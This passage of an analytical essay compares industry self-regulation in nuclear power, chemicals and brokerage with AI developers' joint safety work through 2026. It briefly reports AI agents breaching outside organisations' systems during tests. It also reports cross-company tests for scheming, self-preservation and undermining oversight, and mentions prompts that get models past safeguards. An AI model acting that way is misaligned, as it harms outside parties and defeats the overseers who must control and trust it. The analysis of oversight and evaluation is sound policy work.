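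INPO relies on peer inspection. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes the inspections as they stood after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. INPO visited each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, some employed by INPO and some on loan from other operators, spent five to six weeks inspecting each site. That works out to 33 inspections and about 3,600 person-weeks of work a year, or around 75 people inspecting full time. AI developers have fewer sites, but an AI model changes much more in two years than a reactor does.

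The results go to the company concerned, and then to its peers. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives meet in a closed session at an annual conference and see all the plants ranked from best to worst. The public doesn't see the ranking, but an executive whose plant comes last has to face the people whose business it puts at risk.

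Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of why the nuclear industry's self-regulation worked, credits it with transforming safety at US plants. The title refers to the operators' shared fate, since another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. This shared risk lowers the trust needed in the assurance game. The operators also had less to gain by cutting corners, because government regulation limited economic competition between them. AI developers may share a reputation too, but they compete much harder.

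INPO could also call on the NRC, which Rees describes as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant itself, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who ignored his colleagues' disapproval therefore risked having a reactor shut down. INPO may have rarely needed to go to the NRC because executives believed that it would.

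Other observers had a lower opinion of the regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the campaign group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the commission had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If POGO was right, the threat of NRC action was fairly weak, and any improvement owed more to the operators' pressure on each other. The plants may also have been less safe than Rees believed.

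The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. All US nuclear operators belong to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Three Mile Island also led the NRC to change its rules, and operators were gaining experience every year. Rees studied INPO closely and his explanation is plausible, but a detailed history can't separate the effect of peer inspection from the other changes that followed the accident.

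After the 2010 oil spill, a presidential commission proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. In its report, quoted in Petroleum News, the commission warned that self-regulation by businesses has a "highly checkered history". The commission also thought the model would need some rethinking because the oil industry was more fragmented than the nuclear industry.

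### A financial regulator that its members pay for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which AI developers have named as the model for their planned standards body, has much more formal power than INPO. It oversees US brokerage firms, which buy and sell securities for the public. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by the firms it oversees. But the law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep trading as before.

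FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court. In November 2024, an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A self-regulator may therefore legally need to allow for government review before it imposes its harshest penalty.

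The record of FINRA and its predecessor, NASD, is mixed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded stocks on Nasdaq, the market NASD ran. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. Any dealer could have won business by offering a better price, so the pattern suggested that dealers were cooperating. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police the market properly.

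If the dealers were cooperating, they were acting much like the cartel that Gomez fears AI developers might form, and their self-regulator did little to stop them. Academics using public price data, and then a government agency, exposed the problem.

More recently, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public database to study misconduct by individual financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year. Some firms were evidently willing to hire people whom their competitors had dismissed, even though the records were public.

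These figures show that a lot of repeat offending can continue despite public records, inspections and penalties. They don't show that FINRA failed, because nobody knows how much misconduct there would have been without it. FINRA also missed some very large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that examiners had not properly followed up on warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business largely outside its jurisdiction. AI audits limited to a developer's flagship product would similarly leave its other systems unexamined.

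### What the successful arrangements had in common

The table compares the industries on four features. Responsible Care has two rows because outside certification changed one of them.

| Case | Repeated contact | Public text | Inspection | Outside enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone standards | Yes | Yes | Not as a condition of working together | No, but incompatible products fail | More alliances |
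| Responsible Care before certification | Yes | Yes, but vague | No | None for the code | Pollution no better, perhaps worse; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes, of management systems | None for the code | No detectable further effect |
| INPO | Yes | Assessments are private | Yes, by peers for weeks | Yes, the NRC | Probably much safer plants, but no comparison group |
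| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the SEC | Misconduct continues; level without FINRA unknown |

Repeated contact can't explain why some arrangements did better than others, because all of them had it. Chemical companies met often and still polluted at least as much as outsiders. A public text doesn't explain the difference either, since INPO keeps its assessments private and has the best reputation of these arrangements. That is a problem for the published-standard view, though INPO is good evidence for the part of that view about checks. Operators may also have been more willing to admit faults because the public wouldn't read about them.

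Inspection backed by an outside enforcer is the arrangement most closely associated with good results, though the evidence comes mainly from INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body. Inspection alone seems to have added little in the chemical industry. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the more effective programmes also include forums where members discuss problems and negotiate new rules. Contact between competitors may therefore be useful as part of a stricter arrangement, even if it does little by itself.

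This pattern comes from a handful of cases and could easily be a coincidence. The four features can each be present or absent, which makes 16 possible combinations, and the table covers only four. Phone standards and early Responsible Care have the same combination, yet their results look different, probably because a phone maker gained nothing by breaking the standard, while a chemical company could save money by doing so. Every case also involved repeated contact, so we can't tell from the table whether inspectors and penalties would have worked among companies that never met.

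The outcomes aren't comparable either. Researchers counted alliances in one industry, emissions and accidents in another, and misconduct in a third. None asked companies how likely their rivals were to keep a costly safety measure, so none measured trust as defined here. INPO came closest to making such beliefs matter, because its members lent each other inspectors and learned which plants were weakest. But an executive who saw a competitor at the bottom of the ranking had good reason to trust it less, and may have taken more comfort from the NRC's power to shut it down.

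## What AI developers' joint work has shown so far

AI developers have worked together on safety since 2023 while competing for the same customers, so their record is the most direct evidence of whether joint work builds trust. They have shared warnings, tested each other's models and planned a standards body. Each has also made public promises about its safeguards, and outsiders have checked how well it kept some of them.

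### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In their joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*), the founders promised to advance tests and benchmarks and develop a public library of solutions. Askell and colleagues had recommended much the same four years earlier. The Forum says its main jobs are to support best practice and standards, advance research, and help its members and others share information.

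In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and concerning capabilities. For example, an engineer at one company might find a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The same prompt may work on a rival's model, so a warning could prevent harm. The sender takes a small risk because the rival learns about a flaw in the sender's product, but even careless companies want to receive such warnings.

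The incidents of summer 2026 were an early test of this kind of sharing. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems prompted a wave of similar admissions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One came from Anthropic, which disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. If developers had been warning each other privately about near-misses, they might have searched their own records before July. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so perhaps they did. But the order of events suggests that OpenAI's public embarrassment did more than the private channel to bring out the others' failures. Admitting a failure is also less damaging after a rival has done the same, so the later admissions aren't necessarily evidence of trust.

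The companies cooperate most readily when a danger threatens all of them. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. All eight depend on encryption, so none of them gives anything up by recommending the move. The same pattern appeared in the chemical industry, where joint work probably reduced accidents at members' own plants but didn't reduce the pollution that harmed their neighbours.

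### Testing each other's models in 2025

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its usual filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

| | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
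| **Main subjects** | Following the right instructions, resisting attempts to get round safeguards, making things up, scheming | Flattering users, helping with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight |
| **Some findings** | Good at following the right instructions; refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy | o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse |

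Both companies let a competitor publish unflattering results, which took some confidence that the competitor would be fair. However, the models were already on sale, so each company's main concession was to give up its filters, and only for the tests.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, about three weeks before the results came out, so Anthropic's findings described models that OpenAI was already replacing. A rival would have learned how those models behaved, but little about whether OpenAI was being careful with its next product, and nothing about whether it would delay a launch because of a bad result.

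The two companies could evidently keep their small safety arrangement going during a commercial dispute, much as the European security talks continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. At the start of August, Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But the dispute also shows that the arrangement had done little for trust in general, since Anthropic was accusing its testing partner of misusing an ordinary account.

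If the first round had raised trust, the companies should have been willing to risk more in the second. The binding agreement they discussed in 2026 would have made testing more regular, but it would still have excluded unreleased models, and it's unclear whether they signed it. The proposed terms were not clearly riskier for either side than those of 2025, so they are little evidence that trust had grown, though fear of antitrust law may explain some of the caution.

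### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have held working-group meetings on a safety standards body since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a target launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. One news aggregator has since reported that a body already exists, but that is unconfirmed.

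The companies first wanted federal oversight. They turned to a body of their own after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The plan also currently lacks the backing of a government agency, the feature most closely associated with good results in other industries. The brokers' regulator has such an agency above it, and the nuclear operators' institute could call on one.

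The three companies also hadn't settled whether the authority would test models itself or only write the standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. Their choice will be informative because testing would require more trust. A body that only writes standards needs little from its members beyond their engineers' time. A body that tests unreleased models would need to see each member's most valuable secrets, and the members would have to trust its staff not to pass them on. An unsafe developer would also have more reason to object to testing.

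Prothom Alo adds that the authority would turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. The companies are also considering having it help developers check advanced models before release, partly because the US government's testing centre may lack the money and technical capacity to do so. This is a sensible reason to set up such a body even if its members distrust each other, so stalled government action explains the plan at least as well as growing trust does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the leading developers had to create such a body even without government support.

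Still, the working group had met several times before the federal plan's failure became public, and its members kept going after they lost the government's backing. If the process view is right, those months of meetings should have taught them something about each other. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the published reports cover what the body might do and who might run it, but not what the companies told each other about their own failures.

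Meta, xAI and Chinese developers aren't among the companies reported to be in the group, which limits what it could achieve even if the talks went perfectly. Suppose a member is certain that its two partners will keep their safeguards, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that each of two rivals outside the group will. If those rivals decide independently, the chance that all four companies keep their safeguards is 36%. If any one of the four could take the member's customers by dropping its safeguards, that chance is still well below the 2/3 required in the original assurance game.

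### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic also committed to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The two companies hadn't negotiated a common text, so this was more like one rival publicly matching another than joint standard-setting.

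The pledge was harder to carry out than to make. In October both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, 32 days after Anthropic's announcement.

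| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty on more limited terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| **Access** | For METR, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Chosen to suit each project; can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
| **What is closed** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever lies outside the agreed project |
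| **Publication** | METR can publish without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Evaluators can publish findings, subject to disclosure periods; Apollo can also explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Less trusted evaluators start with narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic has also given up a veto over METR's findings, which is the most informative of these terms. An unsafe developer could easily accept an inspector it could silence, but would be much less willing to let that inspector publish a damaging conclusion.

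OpenAI's terms are looser in some ways and tighter in others. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. If they work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, roughly what the nuclear operators' institute spent inspecting one site. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, and "cool off periods".

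Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to particular projects isn't the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also points out that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. If he is right, Anthropic went first, and OpenAI immediately promised to match it but has only partly done so. A rival should probably trust OpenAI slightly less than if it had fully delivered, but more than if it had delivered nothing.

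Other pressures explain OpenAI's move well. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging that its culture put growth above safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in the same month the state proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. A company that expects the government to send in monitors has good reason to invite its own first, on terms it can influence. Anthropic faced much of the same pressure, and both companies choose who inspects them.

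Amodei's explanation for why rivals match each other doesn't depend on trust either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he says, other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In assurance-game terms, competition for staff reduces what a developer gains by dropping a safeguard, so it may keep the safeguard whatever it believes about its rivals. The mechanism is plausible, but the only support offered here is a chief executive's favorable account of his own strategy.

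The programmes may still help to build trust later, because METR now works inside both companies. Each can read METR's reports on the other, which are much better evidence than the other's press releases. If METR reported that Anthropic had kept a safeguard through a difficult month, OpenAI would learn something it could hardly have learned from years of committee meetings. The arrangement resembles the single inspectorate that competing developers would need, but the two companies give METR different access, and METR has no common standard to apply.

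### Promises made to governments

Developers have also made promises alongside one another, usually at a government's invitation. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House eight commitments on testing, security, openness and research, and nine more companies joined them later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

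The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They may have better security than that, because the scores measure disclosure and a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. But a developer can't tell from its competitors' public statements whether they are protecting their weights, so this commitment gives it almost no grounds for trust.

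At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company will use. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published such policies, so at least eight of the 20 had not published one, the easiest part of the promise, when METR made its count. The 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are among the rivals that leading developers worry about most.

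The published frameworks have large gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each point from the others would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies said at what level of capability they would stop developing a model. Rivals would need this information most, because it would show when a company intended to hold back even to its own disadvantage.

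The gap between 35% and 52% is also relevant to the process view. Only some of the twelve companies belonged to the Forum, but its four founders had worked together there for about two years, and everyone could read the published frameworks. If that work had led the founders to adopt the best published ideas, at least one of their frameworks should have scored closer to 52%. Perhaps the engineers learned from each other and their lawyers kept the results out of the published text. But if a company won't copy a good safeguard that a competitor has already published, more meetings probably won't change that.

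The White House Accord has more definite terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, and submit to outside audits. A committee of independent directors would oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

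Rivals can at least partly check these commitments, for example by whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that publicly promises these steps and doesn't carry them out. But each company can choose its own auditor, and hiring one doesn't show that the audit will be thorough. Because the government brought the companies together and announced the dates, full compliance would show rivals that the companies do what the White House asks, but not that they would keep safeguards without being asked.

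### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework also differs from a standard in who can change it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with formal risk management standards. Recognised bodies approve those standards by consensus, and the standards draw on decades of practice. A developer writes its framework alone and can change it at any time, so a rival that relies on the framework is trusting the developer to leave it in place.

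The frameworks have also covered different dangers. In 2025, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also covered AI that speeds up AI research. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still take a risk that a competitor had promised to avoid. Readers would need to compare the documents line by line to notice this. The planned Standards Authority could help if it turns the separate promises into one set of tests.

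The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It called Anthropic's comparatively detailed but judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The deadlines are an obvious explanation for the improvement.

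OpenAI's April 2025 framework said that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first make sure that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is an assurance game, in which OpenAI would keep its safeguards as long as its rivals kept theirs. Stating the condition openly is reasonable, and better than making an absolute promise that the company would break under pressure. But OpenAI wouldn't need the condition if it fully trusted its rivals.

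### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse the change. The change seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds.

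This is probably the clearest evidence so far of how much trust joint work has created. By February 2026, Anthropic had belonged to the Frontier Model Forum for two and a half years, exchanged warnings with its rivals under the 2025 agreement, and tested OpenAI's models. It still would promise to stop only if it was comfortably ahead. If it had been confident that its rivals would also stop, it would have had less need for a lead.

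The evidence isn't conclusive, because the competitors Anthropic worried about may have been ones it had never worked with. A company could trust Google and OpenAI and still fear xAI or a Chinese developer. The decision also depended on the payoffs. If a few months' lead had become valuable enough to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust in every rival wouldn't have kept the promise in place.

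It is unclear whether any rival changed its own safeguards in response. The fuller frameworks of that summer suggest no general retreat, but companies facing legal deadlines might have updated them regardless of what Anthropic did. OpenAI already had its own condition about competitors. A weaker promise by Anthropic could have given it a reason to use that condition, but the trigger was a rival's release of a dangerous system, not a change in a policy document.

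### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's disclosure

Nine months later, in late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety. It adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training each new model and using it for capabilities research on the next one.

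On its face, this is the kind of conduct that would show trust. Rivals could use the six weeks to catch up, and no court or regulator had ordered Anthropic to wait. But a company that is well ahead can afford to wait even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Suppose a developer with a comfortable lead gets 3 instead of 0 when it alone keeps its safeguards, and the other payoffs in the original assurance game stay the same. If *p* is the probability that its rival keeps its safeguards, then:

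- keeping its own is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*;
- dropping them is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Keeping them is better whatever *p* is, so the delay may not be evidence of what Anthropic thinks of OpenAI or Google. The delay also fits the February policy, which allowed for pauses when the company had a significant lead, and Amodei's campaign for a law, since a company that asks Congress to slow everyone down looks more sincere if it has slowed down itself. He describes the steps as unilateral, and his account doesn't suggest that they depended on anyone else's promise.

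The delay may be better evidence that rivals can trust Anthropic than that Anthropic trusts them. A company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to give up six weeks unless it was far ahead. But competitors mostly can't check what would have happened otherwise. A training run can slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a bug, and a company could present that as restraint. METR's staff might be able to confirm the 14-day wait, because Anthropic could show them when it finished training a model and when researchers began to use it.

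According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how the "perplexity" of its base models had fallen over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the measure as a way to pace AI progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower figure means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

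Competitors can learn from these figures how fast OpenAI's basic training methods are improving, which companies normally guard closely. Publishing first was a modest risk, and the kind of gradual opening that Askell and colleagues recommended. But the figures show how capable the models are, not how careful OpenAI is with them. As with advance notice of training runs, a rival that sees it is falling behind may cut its own tests. If Anthropic or Google publishes comparable figures, and each company then reveals something more sensitive, that would be much better evidence of growing trust than anything in the record so far.

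### Nobody has measured the trust

No published study appears to have measured what AI developers believed about each other before and after any of this joint work. Researchers have counted commitments, graded documents and described agreements, but these methods can't show whether OpenAI's staff became more confident in Anthropic after August 2025, or whether the people who choose launch dates noticed the tests. Without such measurements, a supporter of the process view can say that the 2025 tests helped bring about the standards body, and a sceptic can say that the Hugging Face incident and the stalled White House order would have led to it anyway.

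An easy first step would be to ask safety staff and executives at the six signatories how likely each of the other five companies is to meet each of the Accord's deadlines, then compare the answers with what happens. If each company gives one answer per rival, there would be 30 forecasts for every deadline, including six that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make about each other. If those three have learned about each other through the working group, their six forecasts should be more accurate than the other 24.

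Asking whether rivals will hire an auditor is too easy a test by itself, because every company may correctly expect the others to do it. The researcher should also ask about harder choices, such as whether a rival would delay a launch after a failed safety test, and should ask again after the Standards Authority has been running for a year. The three founders may have begun with more faith in each other than in Meta or xAI, so the change in their answers would matter more than the level. If they came to trust each other more and their predictions also became more accurate, there would be good reason to credit the joint work with some of the change. The evidence would be stronger if their trust in companies outside the group had not changed, since a new law or another serious accident would probably have affected how they saw all their rivals.
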